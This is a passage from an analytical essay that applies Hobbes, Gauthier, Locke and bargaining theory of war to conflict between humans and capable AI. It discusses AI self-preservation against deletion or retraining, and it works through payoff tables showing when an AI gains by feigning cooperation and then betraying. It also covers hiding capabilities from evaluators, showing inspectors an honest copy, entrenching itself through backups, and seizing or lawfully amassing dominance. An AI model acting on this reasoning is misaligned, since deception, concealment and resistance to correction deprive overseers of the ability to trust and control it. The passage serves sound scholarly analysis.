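The other route is conquest, which Hobbes discusses in chapter 20, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. People submit to a victor who could otherwise kill or imprison them. Hobbes gives this ruler the same rights as one whom people chose. People choose a ruler because they fear one another, and they submit to a conqueror because they fear him, but Hobbes thought that promises made out of fear could be binding. The ruler's right comes from the submission, not from the victory. A captive in chains owes nothing and may justly kill his master, but someone who receives his life and physical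 liberty in exchange for obedience has made a binding promise.

On Hobbes's account, an AI that took control of Earth could become its rightful sovereign if people submitted in return for their lives. This assumes that an AI can hold sovereign power at all, and few readers today would accept the conclusion. Hobbes considered the objection that a sovereign's unlimited power is dangerous, and answered that perpetual war is much worse.

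Hobbes's bargain also assumes that the victor gains something by sparing people, namely their labour and obedience. An AI with enough machines might need neither, and a conqueror who has promised nothing is free to decide what to do with those who surrender. How such an AI would treat people depends partly on what it could get from them, just as a ruler's treatment of his subjects may depend on the taxes they pay.

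### The Fool

In *Leviathan*, a character called the Fool poses the most direct challenge to integration. He keeps his agreements only when doing so benefits him. He accepts that breaking a promise is called unjust, but asks why it should be unreasonable if he gains from it. Hobbes says the Fool's case is strongest when the gain is large enough to let a man ignore "the power of other men". An AI that achieved dominance would gain something close to this.

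Hobbes limits his reply to cases where the other party has already done its part or a common power can enforce the agreement. He argues that a choice is reasonable only if its good result was foreseeable, so a traitor who succeeds by luck has still chosen badly. He also argues that nobody in a state of war can survive without allies. Someone who "declares he thinks it reason to deceive those that help him" can join an alliance only if its members make a mistake, and he cannot count on their mistakes. Similarly, Hobbes says that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to seize the throne, and that if he does seize it, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

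Hobbes's argument works well for an AI that depends on people for its electricity, repairs and legal protection. If the AI expects to need them indefinitely and they would notice a betrayal, keeping its word is in its interest.

Hobbes's reply is weaker for an AI that will one day need no allies. A sufficiently capable system might build its own power plants and use copies of itself as confederates. It might also predict or cause other people's mistakes, and then relying on those mistakes would no longer be foolish. It would also have little reason to worry about setting a bad example if no one left was strong enough to follow it.

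Hobbes's Fool also says openly what he thinks, but a more careful Fool would keep quiet. Suppose the AI and the catalyst company play the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9. After ten rounds, the AI will be too strong for the company to punish, so it will be able to cheat in every round and still receive 5. The AI can compare three plans.

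| Plan | Value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Cheat now and lose the company's trust | 14 |
| Cooperate forever | 30 |
| Cooperate for ten rounds, then cheat in every round | 37 |

The AI's best plan is to feign cooperation. Hobbes's argument explains why the AI behaves well during the first ten rounds, but gives no reason to expect it to keep doing so afterward.

The company may trade with the AI even if it knows the AI plans to betray it. Suppose that refusing to trade would keep the AI weak and leave the company with 1 in every round, while the betrayal would leave it with 0. If the company's discount factor is also 0.9, ten good rounds followed by nothing are worth 19.5 to it, and refusing is worth only 10. A company with a discount factor of 0.99 would refuse, since trading would be worth about 29 and refusing 100. Refusing is harder when there are many companies, because if the others will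 supply the AI anyway, one that holds back loses its profits without preventing the betrayal.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to give the Fool a better answer in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He considered the consequences of being the kind of agent that would break a promise, whereas Hobbes relied mainly on the consequences of each broken promise. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards those who share it, because this brings the highest utility one can achieve in practice when dealing with them, and once an agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

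Gauthier called an agent of this kind a constrained maximiser. It keeps a fair agreement with a partner it expects to do the same, even when it could gain by cheating. If it expects a partner to cheat, it protects itself from being exploited. A straightforward maximiser takes whichever action benefits it most at the time.

Constrained maximisers do better only if others can tell the difference. Suppose an agent meets a constrained maximiser once. If the agent is honest, its partner recognises this and both get 3. If it is a cheat, its partner recognises it with probability q and also cheats, so both get 1. If the partner fails to recognise the cheat, the cheat gets 5. Its expected payoff is

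q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 4q.

Honesty pays when 3 is greater than 5 − 4q, which means that q must be above one half.

The required accuracy rises when cheats are common, because an honest agent will sometimes trust one and get 0. If half the population is honest, honesty pays only when agents recognise more than 60% of cheats. If a tenth is honest, the figure is about 85%. The argument for honesty is therefore strongest where honesty is already common. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) suggests a related problem, that the argument may work only for one rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a strategy, the newcomer can't treat their honesty as fixed.

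A larger prize also makes honesty harder to sustain. If an unrecognised cheat gains W instead of 5, honesty is the better choice when q is greater than (W − 3)/(W − 1).

| Value of a successful betrayal (W) | Recognition rate needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% |

An imperfect lie detector might therefore keep an AI honest in business but fail when the AI had a chance to take over the world. For the satiable AI, winning everything was worth only about a tenth more than cooperating for a 1% share. That would make W about 3.3 here, and the AI would do better by being honest if others recognised just 13% of cheats.

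Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, raises a simpler objection, that it would be better still to appear trustworthy while remaining ready to cheat. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, meaning that others can partly detect their real intentions. Parfit answered that trustworthiness still benefits an agent mainly while it is negotiating, so an agent that can break a promise quickly and secretly would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to cheat.

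Parfit also denied that it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire. He imagined two people on a desert island. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb, and the victim protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. Ignoring threats was a sensible disposition to acquire, but acting on it now would kill him. Gauthier revised his theory to avoid such results, and Parfit changed the example to challenge the new version.

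Predicting whether an AI will keep a promise against its interests depends less on whether we call doing so rational than on whether its disposition to keep promises will last. People cannot easily stop being honest for an afternoon, but an AI that can edit itself might. It might also show inspectors an honest copy and let a different one carry out the agreement. A useful inspection would have to establish which system will act and that nobody will change it before it does.

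### Can anyone read an AI's disposition?

In one sense, AI systems are far more transparent than people. A developer can copy every number inside a model and run it thousands of times to see how it responds to different temptations, which nobody can do with a business partner.

The philosopher Peter Danielson studied fully transparent agents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his agents are computer programs that can read and run one another. A program can cooperate if its partner would cooperate in return, and cheat otherwise. But if two programs each try to predict the other before deciding, they may enter an endless loop and never move.

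Today's most capable models do not contain a readable rule of this kind. Their behaviour results from many numerical weights, and someone can have all the weights without understanding what the model will do in a new situation. Tests help, but they can't safely cover Carlsmith's dangerous inputs, where a betrayal would really succeed, so an AI's disposition is only partly readable.

Some parties may also be easier to read than others. An AI could become very good at judging people from their words and behaviour while they still understood little of what went on inside it. Two AIs might inspect each other much better than humans could inspect either. Gauthier's argument would then favour cooperation among the AIs, which could leave humans out. Recognising honesty would not help humans much if they had nothing to offer, since a constrained maximiser limits itself only in agreements that benefit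 it.

### Locke's milder state of nature

John Locke had a less bleak view of life without a government. In *Of Civil Government*, the second of his *Two Treatises* (1689), he distinguishes the state of nature from the state of war. He argues that people without a common ruler are still subject to a moral law, which they can discover by reason. It forbids them to harm one another's life, health, liberty or possessions, and anyone may punish a person who breaks it. But people are biased judges in their own disputes and often lack the strength to carry out a just sentence. They set up a government to correct these faults, and it loses its authority if it turns against them.

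Locke's state of nature would be a more hopeful model for relations with AI than Hobbes's, but it depends more on the AI having moral motives. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could understand the moral law perfectly and not care about it. Locke's other safeguard, that anyone may punish wrongdoers, could still work on such an AI. Even without a sovereign, a selfish AI would have a reason to follow the rules if many people, companies and AI systems were willing to punish anyone who broke them, including on behalf of strangers.

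That safeguard fails against an AI too strong for the others to punish, and Locke thought it foolish to create a ruler whom no one could punish. He wrote that people who escape the state of nature by submitting to an absolute monarch are like people who protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be eaten by lions.

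## Could legal rights keep humans and AIs from fighting?

Today's AI systems cannot take a dispute to court, because the law treats them as the property of the companies that made them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this makes a war between humans and capable AIs more likely. They propose letting such AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already can.

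### Which AIs the argument covers

The argument applies to an AI that has goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and has moderate power. Conflicting goals can arise because training shapes an AI's goals only indirectly. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein describe, researchers trained an AI to collect apples in a game world full of monsters, where shields protected it from attack. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields even though they were now useless. Conflict could also arise without a training failure if two hostile groups each built an AI that served them faithfully.

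Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will decide and planning around it. An AI without this ability would not foresee that people might switch it off, so it would take no precautions.

The condition of moderate power excludes very weak and overwhelmingly strong AIs. People can control a very weak AI whatever its goals, and it would gain nothing by attacking because it would lose. An overwhelmingly strong AI could defeat humanity with almost no losses and would need nothing from people, so legal rights would not change its decision about whether to attack. Salib and Goldstein focus on the wide range between these extremes, where an AI might win a war but also has something to lose. Their argument can still apply to an AI that would probably win, since a war could destroy so much that the winner would have been better off keeping the peace.

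### Why attack is the dominant strategy

A company that owns an AI may copy it, change it or delete it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has a strong reason to replace it. The AI can't pursue its own goals separately, because the company owns all its time and everything it earns. If it resists, the police and courts will side with the company. The company keeps the profit from replacing the AI, but everyone who might help enforce that decision faces the danger of retaliation.

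Salib and Goldstein call this situation the state of nature, after Hobbes, and model it as a game in which each side either attacks or ignores the other. Attacks by humans include retraining an AI against its will, and attacks by AIs include any way of stopping people from pursuing their goals. Each side would try to disable the other permanently, since a surviving opponent could strike back. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

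| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore better for the AI whatever humans do. The payoffs are symmetrical, so the same is true for humans, and both sides attack.

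In Salib and Goldstein's payoffs, mutual attack is worse for both sides than mutual peace and has the lowest combined payoff, at 2,000. But each side does worst when it does nothing while the other attacks, which leaves it with a payoff of 0. Salib and Goldstein therefore overstate the case when they call mutual conflict the worst possible result for everyone involved.

The result assumes that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, that a war in which both attack destroys more than a one-sided attack, and that striking back is better than staying passive. If a passive side could instead keep 1,500, perhaps because an AI had backups in many countries, neither side would want to answer an attack with an attack. The game would then become chicken, in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to give way.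 Salib and Goldstein accept that chicken or a stag hunt might be a better model in some cases. They chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest of these games to escape.

### Why a right not to be harmed would do little

Threatening to punish AIs would not help here, because an AI that already expects people to delete it has nothing more to lose by breaking the law. A more promising idea is to forbid people to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. They suggest these payoffs, again with the AI's first.

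| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans exploit the AI, it now prefers obeying (a payoff of 1,500) to attacking (1,000). If the AI obeys, humans prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). The two sides avoid war but, oddly, the AI would do better to attack if humans stopped exploiting it.

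The arrangement also fails if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a successful surprise attack in the original game were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make obedience at least as good for the AI as war, humans would have to give it 1,000 of that, leaving themselves 2,999. They could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so no level of protection would produce a stable peace.

The AI would also have reason to doubt that the protection would last. Anything it gained from such a right would come out of the humans' share, so people would always be tempted to take it back, and more so if they expected the AI to grow stronger.

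### Contracts, property and the power to sue

Salib and Goldstein propose that humans and AIs make ordinary contracts with each other to avoid fighting. For example, a company might sell computing time to an AI for the AI's own projects and receive the formula for a vaccine in return. A contract not to attack each other wouldn't solve the problem, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

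A single trade, such as a catalyst design for a survey ship, can itself be a prisoner's dilemma, and Salib and Goldstein give it the same payoffs. A court can change those payoffs. If one side cheats and the other sues, the cheat has to pay damages and both bear some legal costs, which leaves each with 2. If an AI's partner delivers, the AI still gets 3 by delivering too, but cheating now gets it 2 instead of 5. If the partner cheats, the AI gets 2 by delivering and then suing, and 1 by cheating as well. Delivering is best in both cases, and the threat of a lawsuit is usually enough without anyone going to court.

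Contracts would mean little to an AI without the other two rights. Its maker could take whatever it earned if it could not own property, and people could force it into bad bargains by threatening to destroy it if it could not sue for damage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Portugal, where inquisitors pursued wealthy Jewish merchants and seized their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portuguese partners because they could not recover loans to anyone the Inquisition imprisoned.

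Reputation can also make people keep their word. Filan (2025) raised this objection with Salib in episode 44 of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He pointed out that most purchases are too small to be worth a lawsuit and that customers can warn one another about a dishonest company. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal, but thought it works best in small communities where the same people deal with each other repeatedly. A large economy also needs people to trust strangers. Salib asked listeners to imagine Apple without any legal protection, so that anyone with the passwords to its bank accounts could take all its money.

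### How small trades could outweigh a war

One honest trade brings each side 3, while a successful surprise attack brings the attacker 5,000. But an attack ends the relationship, whereas trade can continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib imagines the two sides choosing between war and trade each day. At one trade a day, reaching that total would take about four and a half years.

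This sum counts a trade many years away as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein suggest that discounting would simply increase the number of trades required, but if an AI is impatient enough, no number will do. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). This is more than 5,000 only if

δ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

At a discount factor of 0.99, trading forever is worth only 300. How patient an AI must be from year to year to prefer peace depends on how often the two sides trade. If they trade daily, the required discount factor is equivalent to about 0.80 a year. An AI that discounts the future only because the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each year values trade at about 10,400 and keeps the peace. If the chance is 25%, it values trade at about 3,800 and attacks.

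The model may understate the value of peace because it leaves out the 3,000 that each side gets in the original game by pursuing its own goals undisturbed. If trading partners also get this 3,000, trade has to add only 2,000, which takes 667 rounds. Even the AI that sees a 25% yearly risk would then prefer peace.

The model also makes peace look easier than it is by giving an attacker a total of 5,000 however many trades came before, as if attacking erased its earlier gains. In a three-round version in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, each trade brings 4 and a surprise attack brings 10. Three trades bring 12, so both sides trade to the end. But an AI that could keep its earlier gains would do better to trade twice and then attack, for a total of 18. This is the careful Fool's strategy of cooperating until betrayal brings more. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a note that the game must have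 no fixed end. If its past gains are secure, an AI will keep the peace only while it expects enough from future trade.

The model also assumes that victory brings a one-time gain, while trade brings gains every round. But a victorious AI could keep using the factories and power stations it captured. If these gave it more each round than trade with people would, conquest would be the better choice at every discount factor. Trade can therefore keep the peace only if people contribute more to the AI's goals than the AI could get from their resources without them.

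### What people could sell to a more capable AI

Humans and AIs could trade existing resources, such as land and computers, but such trade gives them a reason for peace only until each resource has reached whoever values it most. After that, people would have to sell their work. People might remain better than AIs at some tasks for a long time, particularly tasks that require skilled hands. Salib and Goldstein expect this advantage to eventually disappear, but argue that trade could continue even then because of comparative advantage.

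Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than others would. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Alice is faster, but doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty.

An AI that wants to discover prime numbers could hire people for the same reason. Suppose controlling a repair robot would take ten hours of its chips' time, but a person will do the repair in exchange for a vaccine formula that takes the AI one hour to produce. Hiring the person gives the AI nine more hours to search for primes. If it becomes better at finding primes, those hours become even more valuable to it, so greater ability does not necessarily end the trade. But the argument requires the AI's scarcest resource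 to be something people don't need to live and work, such as advanced chips rather than energy.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Saumitra Jha found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is stronger evidence that trade itself makes a difference, since peaceful cities may also attract more trade. But neither study involved a group that might soon be able to do all of the other group's work.

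### Law as a focal point

If trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, legal rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which war is still possible. An AI does best to trade if it expects humans to trade, but to attack if it expects them to attack.

Let V be the value of long-run trade to the AI and q the probability that humans will attack. Trading is better for the AI when

(1 − q) × V > q × 1,000 + (1 − q) × 5,000.

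If V is 5,001, the AI has reason to attack if it thinks there is even a 0.1% chance that humans will attack. That threshold rises to 50% if V is 6,000 and 83% if V is 10,000. Trade that is only slightly better for the AI than conquest therefore does not reliably prevent conflict.

Salib and Goldstein think the law could help by acting as a focal point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If the law recognised AIs' contracts, then judges, police officers and companies would know how they should treat AIs, and AIs could plan accordingly. This would be useful even if the law didn't change what anyone stood to gain or lose.

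For the same reason, Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights as soon as AIs can benefit from them. People could take everything a weak AI produces, so paying it for its work would be a costly sign that they intended to cooperate. A promise to a strong AI would be less convincing, because people might make it only out of fear.

### Who is playing, and how much they depend on each other

Salib and Goldstein treat humanity as one player and AIs as another. They support treating AIs as one player by pointing out that copies of an AI with the same goals might act together, and that the first human-level AI might discourage investment in others. Treating humanity as one player is harder to justify, because their own account of the danger begins with a company that keeps the profit from replacing an AI but shares the risk with everyone else.

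Extended versions of the model replace humanity with a particular organisation or change how much the two sides need each other. The table lists the AI's payoff first and its human counterpart's second.

| Situation | Both attack | Only the AI attacks | Only the human side attacks | Neither attacks | Can peace last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate economic dependence | 500, 500 | 4,000, 0 | 0, 3,000 | 3,500, 3,500 | No |
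| Deep economic dependence | 500, 500 | 3,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | Yes |
| AI that needs the company that built it | 200, 500 | 1,500, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | Yes |
| AI that no longer needs the company | 800, 800 | 5,000, 0 | 0, 2,000 | 4,000, 4,000 | No |
| Government and its national security AI | 700, 1,000 | 1,800, 400 | 200, 1,500 | 3,500, 3,500 | Yes |

With moderate dependence, humans would rather live in peace with a peaceful AI than attack it. But the AI still gains by attacking peaceful humans, so humans expect an attack and strike too, which leads to a war they didn't want. With deep dependence, a surprise attack would destroy so much of what the AI relies on that peace is better for both sides.

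In the two company games, an AI's dependence on its maker can keep it peaceful early on but gives it no lasting reason to stay that way. A new AI needs its maker's computers and engineers, so it gets only 1,500 by attacking. Once it can get these elsewhere, attacking yields 5,000 and peace breaks down.

Where peace can last, it can do so even if the two sides are quite suspicious of each other. In the government game, each side does better by staying peaceful unless it thinks the other is more than about 77% likely to attack. This figure depends on invented payoffs, and nobody knows how much an AI would lose by attacking a government.

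Another version gives each side a third option. The AI can entrench itself by becoming essential to important services, keeping backups and finding political allies. The government can manage the relationship by granting computing power in stages, giving the AI a minority share of political power and keeping vital machines dependent on human maintenance. If both choose these options, each gets a payoff of 4,800, compared with 4,000 if both leave each other alone.

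Mutual attack is still a weak equilibrium in this version. A side that expects an attack gets 500 whether it attacks or chooses its third option, so it has no reason to switch. But even a small chance that the other side will choose its own third option makes switching worthwhile. The high payoff for peace also comes with a danger, because an AI with essential services, backups and political allies already has much of what it would need for dominance.

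### Dominance by lawful means

An AI with property rights might gain dominance without attacking anyone. Suppose it owns 1% of the world's wealth and its holdings grow by 20% a year, while everyone else's grow by 3%. It would own half of everything after about 30 years and more than 90% after 45. Every trade along the way could leave its human partners richer. But if it owned the power stations, employed most of the voters and paid most of the taxes, officials might not dare to enforce a court ruling against it.

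Salib and Goldstein mainly consider the danger that an AI would use its wealth to prepare an attack. It might begin with moderate power and use its rights to become stronger until it neither feared nor needed people. They reply that such an AI would have attacked immediately if it had no rights, so the rights would at worst delay the war. They concede that the delay could make things worse, because humans might have won the earlier war but would have no hope of winning the later one.

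Their reply also relies on war being almost certain without rights, which is true in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt. If humans and AIs would have kept an uneasy peace anyway, granting rights could create a new danger. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, which describes a similar plan for bringing AIs into the legal system, also admits that giving rights to AIs that show signs of misalignment appears risky.

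To limit the danger, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, buying weapons or investing in political influence. It could also require them to report how they use their computing power. The penalty for a violation should reflect how much it could have helped the AI escape control. A fine based on the harm done would be too small, since an AI that secretly improved itself might not have harmed anyone yet. They would also deny AIs general rights to privacy and to copy themselves freely. People could strengthen their own position by preparing a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, since that would hurt an AI more than it hurt them.

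These measures are better suited to preventing a secret military build-up than to stopping an AI from becoming very rich through honest business. Governments already use competition law and taxes to limit economic power. But in the example above, it would take a yearly wealth tax of about 14% to stop the AI's share from growing. The AI might reasonably see a tax that high as a way of revoking its property rights.

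### Could AIs trust humans to keep the bargain?

People could also revoke the rights openly. Salib and Goldstein think people would have less reason to revoke them than to revoke a simple right not to be harmed, because people would profit from trading with AIs. Foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants often cannot vote, yet governments seldom tax them so heavily that their contracts and property become worthless. An AI might be less secure than a foreign company, which can usually move its business elsewhere and ask its own government for help.

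If AIs had legal rights, humanity as a whole might gain from trade with them, but an AI's owner would lose the right to everything it produced. Owners would therefore have a reason to lobby against AI rights even if everyone else wanted to keep them.

To reassure readers who fear granting AIs rights too early, Salib and Goldstein predict that people would override those rights if AIs caused a disaster. An AI that had done nothing wrong could conclude that it might lose its own rights because of another AI's crime. If it thought this had a 25% chance of happening in any year, and trade was the only benefit it got from peace, it would do better to attack. Making the rights hard to revoke would reassure it, but would also make it harder for people to stop an AI that was lawfully buying up the economy.

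Holding each AI responsible only for its own conduct would reduce the risk to innocent AIs while still allowing the rights to be revoked. Courts would then need to decide whether a million copies of the same AI were one offender or a million, which Salib and Goldstein leave open.

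## Why might a deal fail when both sides want one?

A war between humans and an AI would destroy some of what they were fighting over. If the two sides could foresee how the war would probably end, they could agree to a similar division without fighting and share what the war would have destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational leaders nevertheless go to war. Each side may know things the other doesn't and have reasons to mislead it, or one side may be unable to trust the other to keep a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, developed the second reason. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) drew on both political scientists to explain why cooperation involving AI might fail.

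*Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein 2025) argues that both failures are especially likely between humans and AIs roughly as powerful as humans. Goldstein defines war as any large, violent and sustained conflict that people or AIs fight to achieve a goal. The AIs wouldn't need a government of their own to fight one, since most wars today are civil wars.

### The bargaining range

Suppose the AI and humans are disputing a prize worth 1, such as all the world's computing power. If they fight, the AI wins the prize with probability p, and humans win it with probability 1 − p. Fighting does damage worth a to the AI and b to humans, measured as shares of the prize. The AI can therefore expect p − a from a war, and humans can expect 1 − p − b.

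A deal that gives the AI a share x leaves humans with 1 − x. The AI prefers the deal to war if x is greater than p − a. Humans prefer it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, which means that x must be less than p + b. Both sides therefore do better with a deal than with a war when

p − a < x < p + b.

The shares that satisfy this condition make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the combined losses the two sides would suffer from war, so there is always a range if war causes losses.

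If the AI has a 30% chance of winning a war, and fighting would make it lose 0.1 of the total value at stake and humans lose 0.2, whichever side won, then the AI can expect 0.2 from war and humans can expect 0.5. The bargaining range for the AI's share runs from 0.2 to 0.5. A deal that gave the AI 0.35 and humans 0.65 would leave each side 0.15 better off than a war.

The AI's share depends on the two sides' bargaining strength. Humans could offer barely more than 0.2 if they made the single final offer, while the AI could demand almost 0.5 if it made that offer. Mohseni (2026) points out in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. Humans could therefore reach a peaceful agreement that is better than war and still end up worse off than they were before the AI existed.

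The calculation assumes that neither side enjoys gambling. A satiable AI dislikes gambling so much that the range of acceptable deals becomes far wider. The satiable AI from the earlier examples would prefer a guaranteed 0.04% of all resources to a 30% chance of getting all of them, even if fighting carried no downside except the risk of losing.

The case for a deal also assumes that the two sides can divide the prize. Goldstein suggests that some disputes may have no obvious compromise, such as whether people should be able to switch an AI off. Powell's answer to this kind of worry is that the two sides could always hold a lottery with the same odds as the war. If the AI had a 30% chance of winning control of the switch, the lottery would be worth 0.3 to the AI and 0.7 to humans, while fighting would be worth 0.2 to the AI and 0.5 to humans. But the side that lost the lottery might then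 prefer to fight rather than accept the result.

### When each side expects to win

So far both sides have agreed on the AI's chance of winning. Suppose instead that the AI puts it at 0.6 and humans put it at 0.1. The AI will accept no less than 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and humans will concede no more than 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so no share satisfies both.

Disagreement about the AI's chance of winning a war rules out a deal only if the AI's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than the total cost of war, which is 0.3 here. Excessive pessimism widens the range of acceptable deals. If the AI put its chance at 0.1 and humans put it at 0.6, both would accept any share for the AI up to 0.8.

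Fearon didn't think this fully explained war, because rational opponents should realise that the other side may know something they don't. They could compare what they know, settle on one estimate and find a deal. To explain why they don't, he pointed out that each side also wants a good deal and can often get a better one by lying.

Imagine that humans make a final offer to an AI that knows its own strength. A weak AI has a 30% chance of winning and will accept 0.2, while a strong one has a 60% chance and will accept 0.5. If humans offer 0.5, they avoid war and keep 0.5. If they offer 0.2, they keep 0.8 if the AI is weak, but a strong AI will fight and they can then expect only 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2. Let s be the probability that the AI is strong. The low offer is worth

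(1 − s) × 0.8 + s × 0.2 = 0.8 − 0.6s,

which is more than 0.5 whenever s is below one half. Humans who saw a 30% chance that the AI was strong would do best to make the low offer, even though it carried a 30% risk of war.

They could ask the AI how strong it is, but a weak AI would gain 0.3 by claiming to be strong, so they would learn nothing from its answer. A strong AI could lose some of its strength by proving its claim. Fearon describes a similar problem before the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan could not explain why it was so strong without revealing how it planned to fight. An AI that had found a flaw in a power grid's software would face the same difficulty, because people would repair the flaw as soon as they heard about it.

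An AI may also have a reason to seem weaker than it is. In a model by Mohseni, humans would halt any highly capable AI if they recognised it. If such AIs are not too common, all of them hide their ability, provided that hiding costs less than

(1 − η) × V,

where η is the chance that evaluators detect the concealment and V is what the AI gains by continuing. If V is 10 and evaluators catch 80% of attempts, hiding is worthwhile at any cost below 2. This is true of well-meaning AIs too if they value continuing, so concealment would not show that an AI was misaligned. Mohseni concludes that people shouldn't base the decision to halt an AI on its capability alone.

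### Could inspection produce agreement?

Goldstein gives several reasons why it would be hard to estimate an AI's chance of winning a war against humans. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a probability of victory, and an AI that behaves predictably in tests may use surprising strategies elsewhere. Its designers have limited insight into how it forms its plans. The war might consist largely of attacks on computer networks, with some decisions taking nanoseconds. There would be no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from, and familiar weapons would have different effects. For example, a biological weapon might do nothing to a machine.

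These difficulties make both sides uncertain but don't necessarily make them disagree. Two sides that know equally little might both put the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, and a deal would be easy to find. Goldstein therefore adds that AIs and humans may analyse the same evidence differently, and that people may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools. In the bargaining model, people who were certain of winning would still concede up to 0.2 to avoid the losses of a war. They would concede nothing if they also expected to lose nothing by switching the AI off, and this second belief may be the more dangerous.

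To reduce disagreement, Goldstein proposes better tests of militarily relevant abilities, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games. He also suggests designing AIs that analyse data much as people do. Inspection could help even if it left much unknown. In the example with estimates of 0.6 and 0.1, narrowing them to 0.45 and 0.2 would be enough for a deal, because the AI would then accept 0.35 and humans would concede 0.4.

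A thorough inspection may itself change who would win a conflict, so an AI might refuse to let its opponents examine its defences, just as governments keep their war plans secret. An inspector trusted by both sides could examine everything and publish only an overall estimate, but someone would first have to find an inspector who could understand the AI and not be deceived by it.

Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell notes that British leaders were very uncertain about Hitler's aims during the 1930s, and that as they learned more, they became convinced they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. He also argues that uncertainty is a poor explanation for wars that last many years, since both sides learn each other's strength by fighting. If an inspection showed that an AI was about to become much stronger, people might attack it while they could.

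### When power is about to shift

A commitment problem occurs when a deal both sides prefer fails because one side could later profit by breaking it. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI's chance of winning a war is 30% this year and will rise to 80% next year and stay there. From next year on, the AI will accept no less than 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which leaves humans with at most 0.3, whereas they can expect 0.5 by fighting now.

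A lasting deal that gave humans 0.6 and the AI 0.4 would be better for both than fighting this year. But the AI would have no reason to keep the deal next year. Humans know this, so they may strike first unless the AI can commit itself to keeping it.

The AI could try to buy peace by letting humans have everything this year. Suppose the prize yields the same benefits every year, and a war now would settle its division for good. Averaged over all years, with later years discounted by the factor δ, waiting is worth at most

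(1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.3 = 1 − 0.7δ

to humans. Fighting is worth 0.5, so it is the better choice if δ is above about 0.71. At a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth only 0.37. Patience made cooperation easier in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It makes war more likely here, because patient humans give more weight to the years after they have lost their advantage.

Powell showed more generally that if both sides are very patient, no deal can hold when the shift in power is larger than what they would save by avoiding war. In this example, the amount the AI can secure by fighting rises from 0.2 to 0.7, a shift of 0.5, while avoiding war saves only 0.3.

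This can happen even when neither side is mistaken or malicious. Fearon emphasises that a declining power may attack because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack. He thinks this helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914. They worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, and Russia couldn't convincingly promise not to.

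Instead of going to war, people might be able to stop developing more powerful AI. Mohseni shows that the same commitment problem can make them stop even when continuing could have benefited everyone. Suppose humans now receive 0.6 and an AI receives 0.4. A more advanced version would double the total to 2 but leave humans only 0.4, so they halt development. If the AI could commit to leaving them 0.8, it would get 1.2, and both sides would gain.

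#### The temptation to strike first

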